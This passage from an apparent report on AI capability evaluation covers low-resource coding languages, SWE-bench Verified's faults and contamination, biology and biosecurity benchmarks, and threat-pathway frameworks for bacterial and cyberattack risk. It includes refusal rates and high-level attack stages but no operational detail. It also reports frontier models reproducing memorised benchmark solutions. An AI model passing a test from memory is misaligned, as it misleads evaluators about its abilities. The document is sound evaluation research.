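|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,500,000 | 88.9% |
| Java | 18,700,000 | 86.4% |
| R | 981,000 | 80.1% |
| Lua | 517,000 | 69.1% |
| Haskell | 155,000 | 84.0% |
| Julia | 81,000 | 73.2% |
| Racket | 22,200 | 52.1% |
| Gleam | 2,900 | 0.2% |
| MoonBit | 400 | 1.1% |

Unlike Brainfuck, Gleam and MoonBit weren't designed to be hard, so models' low scores in them are better evidence that a lack of training data can cause a severe weakness by itself. Most of the models' failures in these two languages were syntax errors, including up to 90% of o3-mini's failures in Gleam.

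Repository counts are a poor guide to how weak a model is in a programming language. Haskell has less than a hundredth as many repositories as Python, yet o3-mini scored almost as well in Haskell. It did better in Haskell than in Lua, which has more than three times as many repositories. Giagnorio and colleagues suggest that similarity to a common language also helps. To guess where a model is weak, an evaluator would also need to know how much material existed when its training data ended. The training data for o3-mini ends in October 2023, and even by March 2024 there were only 560 repositories for Gleam and seven for MoonBit.

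Giagnorio and colleagues also trained open models further on the small amount of public Gleam and MoonBit code. Their best method raised scores on the hard problems from about 1% or less to more than 25%. Anyone who can download a model's weights could in principle do the same, so a weakness caused by missing training data may not last after an open release.

Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Coding Assistants Support Emerging Programming Languages?*, studied Cangjie, a language released in 2024 for writing HarmonyOS apps. They translated 248 tasks from two Python benchmarks and tested six models under several conditions. Given only the task, GPT-5 solved 4.8%. With a reference of about 2,100 tokens on Cangjie's syntax, it solved 50.4%. As an agent that could read the documentation and run the compiler, it solved 66.9%.

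The main result from the esoteric languages extends to at least one practical language. A model that appears nearly unable to use a language can often use it fairly well with modest help. The cause of failure differs somewhat, though. In Cangjie, around 83% of the failures without help came from grammar borrowed from other languages, whereas GPT-5.4's Brainfuck was mostly grammatical but wrong. This may be why a short reference helped a lot in Cangjie but full documentation helped little in Brainfuck. Neither study of practical languages tested whether agents would write generators.

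The Cangjie results also show that more help doesn't always raise scores. Qwen3-Coder solved 33.9% of the tasks with the syntax reference but only 19.0% or 21.4% as an agent, depending on the agent software. When GPT-5's prompt included a correct Python solution as well as the syntax reference, its score fell from 50.4% to 37.9% because it used Python conventions in its Cangjie code. When GPT-5 worked as an agent, the Python solution raised its score from 66.9% to 77.0%.

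The conditions changed which model came first. Kimi-K2 beat GPT-5 without help (15.3% to 4.8%), but GPT-5 won with the reference (50.4% to 40.7%). An evaluator with time for only one set-up could easily choose one that understates what the model can do.

Repeated attempts were another form of elicitation that took little compute. Cheng and colleagues gave GPT-5 the syntax reference and ten tries at each task. At least one try succeeded on 96.3% of the tasks that asked for a single function. The agent succeeded on 84.8% and used about eight times as many tokens. The higher success rate from repeated attempts disappears if the user can't tell which of the ten programs works.

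Some of the weakness remained under every condition. Working as an agent from a description, GPT-5 solved 32.1% of the tasks that asked for a whole class (a group of functions that share data). About 68% of its programs compiled, so many of its failures weren't syntax errors. As with SMILES in chemistry, unfamiliar notation explains only part of the low score.

### Similar scores on SWE-bench Verified

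SWE-bench Verified is a well-known benchmark of 500 real problems from Python projects on GitHub. A model has to change a project's code so that hidden tests pass. Sharma and colleagues compared six agents' published scores on this and two other coding benchmarks with their own results for the same agents. The other two benchmarks are Terminal-Bench 2.0, which covers command-line work, and LiveCodeBench v6, which consists of competition problems.

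| | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | LiveCodeBench v6 | Mean of four esoteric languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 78.2% | 75.1% | 84.1% | 99.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.6% | 65.4% | 84.7% | 86.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.2% | 59.1% | 82.1% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73.0% | 60.0% | 81.5% | 32.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.3% | 41.8% | 41.2% | 24.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 76.8% | 50.8% | 83.9% | 11.3% |
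| Highest minus lowest | 6.6 points | 33.3 points | 43.5 points | 88.4 points |

The gap between the best and worst agents is only 6.6 points on SWE-bench Verified but 88.4 points on the esoteric languages. GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 are nearly tied on SWE-bench Verified and LiveCodeBench, but one solved almost every problem in the esoteric languages and the other solved about one in nine.

The score reported for Kimi K2.5 may come from an earlier model, because the study's settings list the agent under that model's name, "kimi-k2-thinking". Without this score, the difference would be 75.0 points on the esoteric languages and still 6.6 points on SWE-bench Verified.

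The gap between models' scores depends on how hard the questions are for them, so a spread of 88.4 points also doesn't mean that the agents' abilities differ 13 times as much as their SWE-bench Verified scores differ. The format of the June study probably widened the gap too, since an agent that built good tools early could reuse them on dozens of later problems. In the March study, the models scored about the same on these four languages. With documentation alone, GPT-5.4 averaged 1.9% and Kimi K2.5 averaged 0.9%. Models can get similar scores when a test is too hard for all of them, as well as when it is too easy.

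Faults in SWE-bench Verified probably helped to narrow the spread of scores. OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. Software engineers had reviewed 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model didn't solve consistently, and found serious faults in at least 59.4% of them. Many of the tests rejected correct solutions, for example because they required a function name that the task description never mentioned.

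That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that failed all of them and solved everything else would score about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so the strongest models had little room to score higher.

OpenAI also found that every frontier model it examined, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, could reproduce parts of some tasks or their solutions from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its reasoning on one of them included details from the project's later release notes. Some of the remaining differences between models may therefore reflect how much of the benchmark they saw in training.

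Testing conditions could also account for some of the 6.6 points, because the published scores come from several organisations with different set-ups. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, scores improved significantly when the research group upgraded its tools, environments and token limits for this benchmark in February 2026, so elicitation affects scores in familiar languages too.

Finding a replacement has been difficult. OpenAI first recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark on which the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Some of these tasks had overly strict tests, which can lower a model's score, while others had tests so incomplete that a partial fix could pass, which can raise it.

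These faults matter for safety because OpenAI uses coding results when deciding whether a model is safe to deploy. A developer who had already cleared Sonnet 4.6 and compared only SWE-bench Verified scores would have seen Opus 4.6 just 0.4 points ahead. Yet Opus 4.6 solved 64 Brainfuck problems to Sonnet 4.6's 12, mostly because Opus 4.6 could build the tools the task required. Brainfuck itself is harmless, but a similar advantage with unfamiliar systems could matter in a cyberattack.

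## Biology research and biosecurity tests: results by task

Testing conditions matter as much in biology as in code. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark of 1,912 tasks on practical research work, such as reading papers, looking up records in databases and planning experiments. For questions about a figure in a paper, it separately tests models that are given the figure, given the whole paper, or left to find it themselves. One leading model's score differed by more than 20 points between these conditions.

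The table shows the best score in each of 11 task families on the public leaderboard for *LABBench2*, which was developed by Edison Scientific, a company that builds AI systems for research. The figure and table questions come in three versions, and the scores here are for the version in which the model has to find the paper itself.

| Task family | Tasks | Best score | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical trials | 120 | 93.3% | GPT-5.2 Pro |
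| Patents | 121 | 90.9% | GPT-5.2 Pro |
| Judging why a study is unsuitable as evidence | 150 | 90.0% | Gemini 3 Pro |
| Text of research papers | 168 | 85.1% | GPT-5.2 Pro |
| Tables | 100 in each version | 70.0% | GPT-5.2 Pro |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | 125 | 61.6% | Gemini 3 Pro |
| Databases | 86 | 45.3% | Gemini 3 Pro |
| DNA and protein sequences | 400 | 44.2% | Claude Opus 4.6 |
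| Figures | 101 in each version | 42.6% | GPT-5.2 |
| Supplementary files | 125 | 36.8% | GPT-5.2 Pro |
| Cloning design | 14 | 35.7% | Claude Opus 4.6 |

GPT-5.2 Pro averages 58.3% and leads five families. Its scores in those five range from 93.3% on clinical trials to 36.8% on supplementary files, the extra documents and data that researchers publish with a paper. Its score on cloning design (planning how to join pieces of DNA) must be even lower, because the best model there scored 35.7%. GPT-5.2 ranks first overall with 60.9% but leads only on figures.

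The gap between 85.1% on the text of papers and 36.8% on supplementary files is surprising, because both task families cover the same kind of research. Laurent and colleagues suspect that the many file types in supplementary material, including spreadsheets and images, cause much of the difficulty. They compare models with each other and not with specialists, so it's also possible that the supplementary questions are harder for everyone.

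All these models are now well behind the frontier.

### Harder than its predecessor

The original LAB-Bench, from 2024, used multiple-choice questions and often gave the model the exact figure or sequence it needed. Models have since scored close to the maximum on some parts of it. Laurent and colleagues compared results on the task families that both benchmarks cover, and every model scored lower on LABBench2, by 26 to 46 percentage points.

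The models scored lower without having lost any ability, probably in part because the new benchmark removed the answer options. A model that knows 40% of the answers and guesses between four options on the rest would score 55%, but only 40% if it had to write its own answers. More of the new tasks also require the model to find its material first. Reaching 60% on the new benchmark would therefore take much more ability than on the old one. If evaluators kept a risk threshold of 60%, a model could fall below it without having become any safer.

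### Supplying the material or leaving the model to find it

GPT-5.2 answered 67 of the 101 figure questions correctly (66.3%) when it received the image, 65 (64.4%) when it received the whole paper as a PDF, and 43 (42.6%) when it had to search for the paper. Having to locate the right figure within a paper lowered its score by only two answers, and most of the drop came from having to find the paper online and access its contents.

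The score that matters for risk is about 66% for a person who already has the paper and about 43% for an agent working alone.

Models can also get sequences in three ways: in the prompt, in a file or through a search. Laurent and colleagues found that models generally did slightly better with the sequence in the prompt than in a file. For cloning design, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 did better with files when they had tools, probably because these sequences often have 3,000 or more letters. Models scored very poorly when they had to look the sequences up.

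GPT-5.2 Pro's scores were artificially low on tasks that supplied sequences as files, because OpenAI's interface didn't accept the right file types.

### Better tools, different weaknesses

GPT-5.2 averages 34.5% without tools and ranks fourth of the five models on the leaderboard. With web search and the ability to run code, it averages 60.9% and ranks first.

More specialised tools can help further, but mostly in a few task families. *BioMedArena* (2026) describes a toolkit for building research agents and reports results for six models on seven of the families. The average score rose from about 50% to 71%. Most of that increase came from databases, tables and supplementary files, where scores rose from 10–25% to 50–65%. Scores on papers, patents and clinical trials rose by less than 10 points each because they were already high. Scores on figures reached only about 26%, which reflects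 the toolkit's reliance on text more than the models' ability to read images.

*Bioinfoysis Technical Report* (2026) found a similar pattern with an agent system that breaks a question into steps and runs code for each. Four models averaged 3.1% on the database questions when they answered directly and 27.6% with the system. On the sequence questions, the system raised all four to between 66% and 75%, above the leaderboard's best score of 44.2%.

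The database scores in these studies come from different models, so they can't be used to rank the tools, but they show that 3.1% is a poor estimate of what a user could get. That score came from a model without tools, which can't open a database, so it mainly measures what the model retained from training.

### How much 14 questions can show

Cloning design accounts for 14 of the 1,912 tasks (0.7%), while sequence work accounts for 400 (20.9%). If every task counted equally, going from zero to a perfect score in cloning design would raise a model's overall score by less than one percentage point.

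The leaderboard instead averages the scores of 15 sub-benchmarks, counting each version of the figure and table questions separately. Cloning design and sequence work have equal weight, so one cloning question affects the average about 29 times as much as one sequence question. Figure and table questions make up six of the 15 sub-benchmarks, or 40% of the average. Neither weighting reflects how much each ability matters for risk.

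Giving a family more weight doesn't make its score more precise. A confidence interval shows the range of underlying success rates that fit an observed score reasonably well. For a score based on a small number of questions, the Wilson interval is a good choice. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z√[p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²]) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Suppose a model gets 7 of 14 questions right. Then p is 0.5 and z²/n is 0.274, and the formula gives 0.5 ± 0.232, or about 27% to 73%. A model that gets 200 of 400 right has the same score, but its interval is only 45% to 55%.

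| | Questions | 95% interval for an observed 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning design | 14 | 27% to 73% |
| One type of sequence task | 20 | 30% to 70% |
| Databases | 86 | 40% to 60% |
| Text of research papers | 168 | 43% to 57% |
| All sequence tasks | 400 | 45% to 55% |

A simpler formula, p ± z√[p(1 − p)/n], gives misleading results when scores are near 0% or 100%. If a model fails all 14 questions, the simpler interval runs from 0% to 0%, which implies certainty that the model could never succeed. The Wilson interval runs from 0% to about 22%.

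Even the best cloning score, Claude Opus 4.6's 35.7%, doesn't establish a narrow weakness. It is equivalent to 5 of 14, which has an interval of 16% to 61%, and the model's average across the leaderboard, 51.9%, is well inside that range. The model may be much worse at cloning design than at other work, or about as good.

A different version of the leaderboard from Edison Scientific puts Gemini 3 Pro first in cloning design with 42.9%, or 6 of 14. Only one question separates the two leaders, so the difference could be due to chance. The leader in sequence work also differs between the versions (52.5% for Gemini 3 Pro in one and 44.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 in the other), and an 8-point difference over 400 questions is harder to attribute to chance. Cloning and sequences are the only families for which the leaderboard combines scores from several ways of supplying the material. The two versions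 probably combine them differently, so which model leads would depend on the calculation.

Refusals can shrink a small test further. Inspect Evals' *LABBench2* (2026), an entry in a public collection of AI evaluations, includes a rerun of GPT-5.2 on part of the benchmark. The model scored 28.6% on cloning design, the same as the original result. The match offers little reassurance because the standard error is 12.5 points and GPT-5.2 declined about 40% of the questions over biosecurity concerns. If it declined six and got four of the other eight right, its success rate on the questions it attempted was 50%, with an interval of about 22% to 78%.

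### Twenty types of sequence task

The 45% to 55% interval for sequence work also needs some care, because the 400 questions come from only 20 templates. A biologist wrote one template for each type of task, and a program turned each template into 20 questions with different sequences or data.

A model that always succeeds on ten of the 20 types and always fails on the other ten would score 50%. That score would describe those 20 types very precisely, but as an estimate of how the model would do on other types of sequence work, it would be only about as precise as 10 successes out of 20, with an interval of 30% to 70%.

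Real models are less extreme, but Laurent and colleagues found very uneven scores across the 20 types. Models did worst at finding or changing a specific part of a long sequence, and better at assessing a sequence as a whole. Tools helped especially with calculations. Laurent and colleagues warn that the combined sequence score can hide weaknesses in particular skills.

Reporting every type separately would show those skills, but each score would rest on only 20 questions. To get a margin of error of no more than 10 points at a score of 50%, an evaluator would need 93 questions per type, or 1,860 for 20 types, almost as many as the whole benchmark has now. Cloning questions are even harder to add because each requires a complete experimental plan that software can check. Messick described this conflict between depth and breadth.

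### Choosing 43 databases

Laurent and colleagues chose the databases more systematically than most benchmark designers choose their material. They used a language model to examine 1,000 recent papers on bioRxiv, where biologists post research before peer review, and record where each paper's data came from or was uploaded. They ranked the sources by how many papers used them, checked the top of the list by hand and added others their own experts recommended. Specialists then wrote questions for each of the resulting 43 databases.

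The papers define what Cronbach and Meehl call a universe of content, and the ranking is a way of sampling from it. Readers can see which universe was chosen, even if they disagree with the choice. The method suits Edison Scientific's aim of measuring help with everyday research, because the most popular databases are the ones that most biologists need.

Ranking databases by popularity would be less suitable for a risk evaluation, because it would leave out a rarely used database even if one stage of a threat pathway depended on it. Expert advice can correct for this if the experts have the pathway in mind.

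The family also has only 86 questions, an average of two per database, which is too few to show whether a model can use a particular database. The list of 43 databases is still a good reason to treat the overall database score as representative.

In announcing the benchmark, Laurent (2026) acknowledged that its range of tasks is still limited and called for deeper tests of specific areas. According to the paper, Laurent and colleagues chose abilities that are both fundamental to research and easy to measure.

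### Known procedures and new approaches

LABBench2 mostly covers ordinary research. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation in Massachusetts, builds tests of abilities that could also help someone cause harm. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models as agents on three computer-based tasks, each related to a step in a threat pathway. Two of the tasks follow published procedures, but the other has none, so the agent has to devise an approach.

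Between 9 and 13 biologists attempted each task. They had a PhD or equivalent experience, had worked in molecular biology for at least a year, and had used Python for at least two years. They had up to five hours per task and couldn't use AI. Their mean scores ranged from 0.20 to 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1. Liu and colleagues report that, on each of the three tasks, every model with a score beat the median expert. Some models have no score on a task because they refused it entirely.

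These comparisons are less impressive than they sound. The 12 experts who averaged 0.33 had a reported uncertainty of ±0.12, which suggests that their scores varied widely. A few may have done very well while the median was far below the mean. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* also points out that every task required programming, which is where models outperformed the experts most consistently. A biologist working with a good programmer might have scored much higher. The low baselines therefore reflect programming skill as well as understanding of the biology.

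On each of the two tasks with a published procedure, at least one model got a perfect score in all ten runs. Models did worst on the task without one, where SecureBio says people were most competitive. Liu and colleagues conclude that models apply established methods at an expert level but are weaker at using their knowledge creatively.

That conclusion is plausible, but it depends heavily on one task, and the models that showed the strengths weren't always the ones that showed the weakness. Three of the eight models refused every attempt at the task without a published procedure, and a fourth refused more than 90%. Two of the three that always refused had perfect scores on other tasks. These results don't show how well the models that refused would have done.

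### Combining theory with tools

*Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)*, by Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues (2026), tested whether language models can operate specialised protein design software. This ability differs from answering questions about proteins and from the abilities of the design software itself. ABLE has one planning task and eight tasks that cover successive stages of a design project. Seven of the 15 models refused every task. Most of the eight that answered were released in 2025.

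Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Pro did best, with perfect scores on four tasks that mainly involved finding information, preparing files or choosing suitable software. On a task that required developing a design strategy, they scored only 0.20 and 0.30, and no other model scored above 0.10.

Eleven specialists attempted three of the nine tasks.

| | Specialists | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
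| Planning the project | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Running the design software | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| Interpreting results | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.92 |

Cai and colleagues conclude that models were weaker when they had to combine biological theory with tools, such as when developing a strategy or interpreting results. However, the best two models beat the specialists at interpreting results. The low scores for developing a strategy fit the conclusion better, but no specialist attempted that task, so it may be hard for people too.

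Some other low scores came from models stopping early. One open model scored 0.29 at running the design software, but 0.97 when Cai and colleagues excluded the runs it had stopped early. Excluding those runs may overstate the model's ability if it tended to stop when it was having trouble. Still, software that prompts an agent to continue might close some of the gap between the two scores.

ABLE also provides a real example of how an average can differ from the chance of completing a chain. Cai and colleagues counted how often each model got a perfect score, in ten runs per task. Gemini 3 Pro's success rates on the eight stages average 71%. Cai and colleagues suggest estimating success on the whole project by multiplying the rates. Four of them are 100%, so the calculation is

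0.3 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.027, or 2.7%.

This estimate is close to the 2.3% for the invented Model B and depends on the same assumptions. The evaluators also gave the model correct results from earlier stages where it needed them, so it never had to deal with its own mistakes.

The success rates are uncertain. Three successes in ten runs gives a 95% Wilson interval of 11% to 60%. The chance of finishing would be about 0.4% if both of the 30% rates were really 11%, and about 11% if both were really 60%. More runs would narrow the range for these tasks but wouldn't show how the model would do on a different project.

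### A leader on knowledge tests but not on agent tasks

In April 2026, SecureBio tested an early version of GPT-5.5 before OpenAI released it. OpenAI had turned off the external filters that normally block some biological content. SecureBio used four knowledge tests, plus ABC-Bench and ABLE.

GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about practical laboratory problems. This was higher than the score of any expert or any other model SecureBio had tested. On two other knowledge tests, the only models that scored higher had refused at least 35% of the questions. On a test of rare specialist knowledge, GPT-5.5 scored 53.2%, behind three earlier OpenAI models, the best of which scored 63.2% on the questions it answered.

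On ABC-Bench, GPT-5.5 did at least as well as GPT-5.4 on every task but didn't lead on any. The top score on two of the three tasks was already perfect, though, so GPT-5.5 could at best have tied for first on those. SecureBio's reviewers thought its biological reasoning was strong, but saw it make simple mistakes such as submitting Python code with incorrect indentation. Someone who had seen only the virology result would have expected it to do better at practical work.

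The ABLE results were inconclusive because GPT-5.5 refused most of the tasks in a large share of runs. The refusals were also hard to score because the model sometimes said it wouldn't help and then gave a partly or even fully correct answer. Scoring these runs as zero would understate its ability, and leaving them out might too. Evaluators have to check both whether a response contains a refusal and whether the rest of it answers the task correctly.

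SecureBio reported the virology score as 52.0% ± 0.3%. The small margin seems to describe how much the score varied across repeated runs of the same test. If the 322 questions are a sample from a larger field, the Wilson interval extends about 5 points in each direction. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than that interval suggests, because every model was tested on the same questions.

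SecureBio's public dashboard now shows scores on more than a dozen measures and combines results into one Bio Capabilities Index. The index makes long-term trends easier to see, but readers need the separate scores to see that a model like GPT-5.5 ranks differently depending on whether a test measures knowledge or action.

### When coverage follows the available data

*BioSecBench-Function*, by Wang, Xu and colleagues at the company LatchBio, tests how well AI agents interpret experimental data about viruses, bacteria and toxins. It has 111 tasks, and the team tested 22 combinations of a model and the software that runs it as an agent. The best combination, Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code, got 50.3% right, not counting refusals.

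Results varied widely by type of task, which the average doesn't show. They were 42.9% on the 87 tasks that used laboratory measurements, 24.1% on the 16 that required interpreting a structure, and 23.6% on the 8 that relied on a sequence. However, Wang and colleagues warn that scores for small groups of tasks are unreliable. Testing 22 combinations doesn't solve this, because all were tested on the same few tasks.

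Score differences between subjects may partly reflect the types of data used in the tasks. The easiest of the five threat-related categories averaged 64.9% and the hardest 27.9%. Twelve of the 13 tasks in the easiest category used laboratory measurements, while the hardest category had the largest share of structure tasks. To separate the effects of subject and data type, an evaluator would need tasks on each subject with each type of data.

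Leaving refusals out of a score can also make a model appear to have a narrow strength. In the easiest category, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 100% with one piece of agent software and 58% with another. The first score was higher because the model refused tasks there that it attempted and failed with the other software. When Wang and colleagues counted refusals as failures, the two scores were 38% and 36%. A high score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many tasks the model answered.

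The benchmark's designers also chose tasks that they had seen agents fail. This makes the benchmark good at finding errors of judgement, but its scores probably understate how well agents would do on a typical sample of the same work.

Of the 56 virus tasks, 37 cover two intensively studied groups of viruses, and no other group has more than four. Wang and colleagues state that this coverage reflects which published data are available.

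The same abundance of published data may also have helped models learn more about those two groups, in which case the viral score would overstate their ability on the others. This is uncertain, because Patil and colleagues found no consistent advantage for protein models on better-represented organisms. Reporting the two groups separately from the rest would be a simple but rough check, because at a score of 50% the margins of error would be about 15 points for the 37 tasks and 21 points for the 19.

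## Choosing tests from threat pathways: bacterial and cyber examples

A benchmark built from whatever data are available has gaps where data are scarce, even on subjects that matter for risk. An evaluator can instead start by choosing a type of harm and a type of actor, then list the broad stages the actor would have to complete, judge where a model could help, and only then write or collect tests. Stages without tests are easy to spot on this list, which a benchmark assembled from existing questions lacks.

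AI developers already accept the principle that tests should be chosen from threat pathways. OpenAI's policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), is to track a category of risk only if there is an identifiable causal pathway to severe harm. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting evaluations, offers sample wording that links each test to a stated threat. Two projects from 2025 applied the principle in much more detail, one to bacterial weapons and the other to cyberattacks.

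### Grouping questions by task

Researchers at two firms, Nemesys Insights and Frontier Design Group, published the Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark in December 2025. In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I*, Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025) argue that long lists of unconnected questions distort the picture of risk. For example, a model could fail 75% of the questions on practical know-how, but the 25% it answers correctly could explain most of one important task. Its score would be low even though it could be very useful for that task.

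An overall score can also overstate progress. If 10 or 20 questions all depend on the same ability, one small improvement in that ability raises the score on all of them and looks like broad progress.

Ackerman and colleagues also compare a model that answers 40% of the questions in every group with one that answers all the questions in half the groups and none in the rest. The second model has the higher overall score, but which model is more dangerous depends on what the groups measure.

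The researchers also object that many earlier benchmarks focus on sophisticated threats, although a small group with little training would ask a model for different help than a government programme would. They add that earlier benchmarks concentrate on biology and neglect the practical organisation of an attack, where they say they have seen models give a lot of help.

### From nine categories to 1,010 questions

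Ackerman and colleagues present bacteria as a pilot subject. They give no other reason for starting there, and they expect to extend the method to viruses and other organisms.

The researchers first drafted a list of the broad activities involved in a bacterial attack, and ten biosecurity experts reviewed it. The resulting list has nine categories divided into 27 elements. They call it a schema rather than a chain because the activities can loop back on each other and an actor can often choose between several routes.

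Evaluators who multiply the success rates of successive stages assume that each stage can be done in only one way. If an actor has two independent routes through a stage, each with a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7² = 51%. Counting only one route would understate the risk.

The same ten experts then named 117 tasks within the 27 elements. They marked each task as essential or merely helpful, noted whether it applied to every attack or only some, and rated how much a language model might help with it. To keep the list useful, the researchers asked for tasks that would stay much the same for at least five years.

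Seven experts and eight people with little or no technical background in biology wrote questions that an actor might ask while attempting these tasks. The non-experts stood in for actors without training. At least three people worked on each task, and five worked on the tasks where the experts thought AI could help most. The group wrote 2,991 questions, which the researchers cut to 1,361 by removing duplicates, unclear questions and questions that were easy to answer without AI.

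The researchers also removed questions that applied to terrorism in general and set them aside for possible use in other benchmarks. This keeps the benchmark focused on biology, but a model's help with general planning then has to be tested separately. The researchers had themselves criticized biosecurity benchmarks for neglecting this kind of help, and their filter brings back part of the problem.

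Ackerman, Kallenborn and colleagues (2025) turned this architecture into a benchmark in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models II*. They collected more than 7,000 candidate questions by asking people to write them, running exercises in which participants played adversaries, and searching existing benchmarks. Then they removed duplicates, checked quality and tested whether each question could reveal uplift, meaning help beyond what existing tools provide. In practice, a question passed the uplift test if ordinary web search couldn't easily answer it. This left 1,010 questions, about one in seven.

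The uplift filter makes each question more informative, because a model that only repeats what a search engine finds adds little risk. But it also makes the overall score harder to interpret. The remaining questions aren't a representative sample of what an actor would need to know, so a score of 50% wouldn't mean the model could help with half of the pathway.

The architecture also covers some categories more than others. Before the final filtering, the largest category had 24 tasks and 279 questions, and the smallest had 5 tasks and 30 questions. If an evaluator averages over all questions, each category's weight depends on how finely the experts divided it, but the hierarchy lets evaluators report each category separately.

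### What the pilot found

In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III*, Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025) tried the benchmark on one openly available model. They had taken steps to keep refusals low, and the model refused only 8.1% of the questions, so they withheld its name. Fifteen experts graded 942 answers from 0 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and hazard. A higher hazard rating means the answer would be more dangerous to publish.

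| Rating | Average | Answers rated 6 or higher | Answers rated 8 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 7.32 | 87.7% | 62.8% |
| Completeness | 4.75 | 42.3% | 13.0% |
| Hazard | 3.43 | 17.8% | 5.0% |
| All three together | | 10.0% | 1.0% |

The model was usually accurate but often left out details that someone would need to carry out the task. An automated test of accuracy alone would have made it look much more dangerous than the experts thought. Ackerman and colleagues concluded that the model posed a relatively low risk.

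That conclusion rests on the experts' reading of the answers. The pilot did not compare people using the model with people using only a search engine, so it shows that some answers might help, but not that anyone would get further with them. It also had no expert baseline. The paper summarises the results in an overall grade of B+ with the lower cut-offs and A− with the higher ones. This grade averages three combined measures and hides the contrast between accuracy and completeness.

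One purpose of the architecture is to show where a model would help an actor most. In the pilot, Ackerman and colleagues found no drastic differences between categories, though the share of answers that reached 6 on all three ratings ranged from 0% to 16.0%. The published percentages imply that the 0% category had only 29 answers. If all nine categories had the same true rate and the answers were independent, results would be at least this uneven about one time in eleven. So the model may have been roughly equally useful at every stage, or it may have had gaps that the benchmark was too small to confirm.

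Some of the paper's numbers are inconsistent. It reports that 124 answers (10.1%) scored above the lower cut-off of a combined risk score, which implies a total of about 1,230 answers, not 942. Perhaps the researchers counted two answers to the same question when it named different bacteria. Another measure is 47.6% overall but at least 75.9% in every category, which is impossible if both calculations used the same rule. The figures in the table above don't depend on that measure.

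### Pricing the stages of a cyberattack

The cyber project came out earlier, in March 2025. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) starts from the cost of an attack. It argues that the main danger is that AI will make stages that used to require a lot of time or skill much cheaper, so that more people can afford a sophisticated attack.

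Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind compare their method to measuring inflation. A statistics office picks a basket of goods that represents what households buy and tracks its price. Similarly, the researchers pick a basket of typical cyberattacks and ask how AI changes the cost of each stage.

The evaluators analysed more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, recorded by Google's threat researchers, along with reports on other incidents. They then chose seven types of attack, including phishing, malicious software and the use of previously unknown software flaws. They preferred attacks that were common, caused severe damage and seemed likely to benefit from AI.

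The researchers then looked for the stages of an attack that take the most time and money. They used a standard division of an attack into seven stages, from gathering information about a target to achieving the final goal. They selected 13 very damaging attacks from 2010 onwards and asked ten of Google's security experts to estimate the working days and direct expenses needed to repeat each stage, assuming a typical Google security specialist did the work without AI. Another expert commented on each estimate.

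A stage counted as a bottleneck if it accounted for at least 10% of an attack's total cost. Preparing the tools for the attack was a bottleneck in nine of the 13 cases and averaged 36% of the cost. Gathering information was a bottleneck in seven and averaged 19%. Exploiting a flaw in the target's systems averaged about 10%.

These shares show why cost can be a better guide than the number of stages a model can do. If sᵢ is a stage's share of the original cost and fᵢ is the fraction of that stage's cost that AI removes, then

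total saving = Σ sᵢfᵢ

With the average shares above, making the 10% stage free saves about 10% of the total, while halving the cost of preparation saves 18%.

This sum fits an actor who could already complete the attack and wants to do it more cheaply, but not one who lacks the ability to complete one stage. That stage can stop them even if it accounts for only 3% of an expert's cost.

The experts estimated how hard each stage of a past attack would be for a specialist. These estimates are not an expert baseline, because they don't show how specialists would score on the tests given to the model. The framework also weights individual techniques by how common each is in real attacks. Rodriguez and colleagues propose combining test results into a cost score, but for the model they tested, they mainly report the percentages of tests solved.

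### Fifty tests and one model

Rodriguez and colleagues used 50 unpublished tests from Pattern Labs, an outside company. In each, the model had to find a hidden piece of text by completing a security task, a format called capture the flag. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was far behind the frontier by the end of 2025, solved 11, including six of the ten easiest but only one of the 12 hardest.

The results varied widely by type of skill. The published percentages and totals imply the following counts.

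| Skill | Tests solved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding detection and identification | 6 of 15 | 40% |
| Developing malicious software | 3 of 10 | 30% |
| Gathering information | 1 of 9 | 11% |
| Exploiting vulnerabilities | 1 of 16 | 6% |

The overall score of 22% doesn't describe any of these well. But the groups are small and may not be equally difficult. The 95% Wilson interval for avoiding detection runs from 20% to 64%, and the one for exploiting vulnerabilities from 1% to 28%. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that the model did better at avoiding detection because those tests relied less on long sequences of perfectly written commands. If so, a newer model that makes fewer typing mistakes might have a very different profile.

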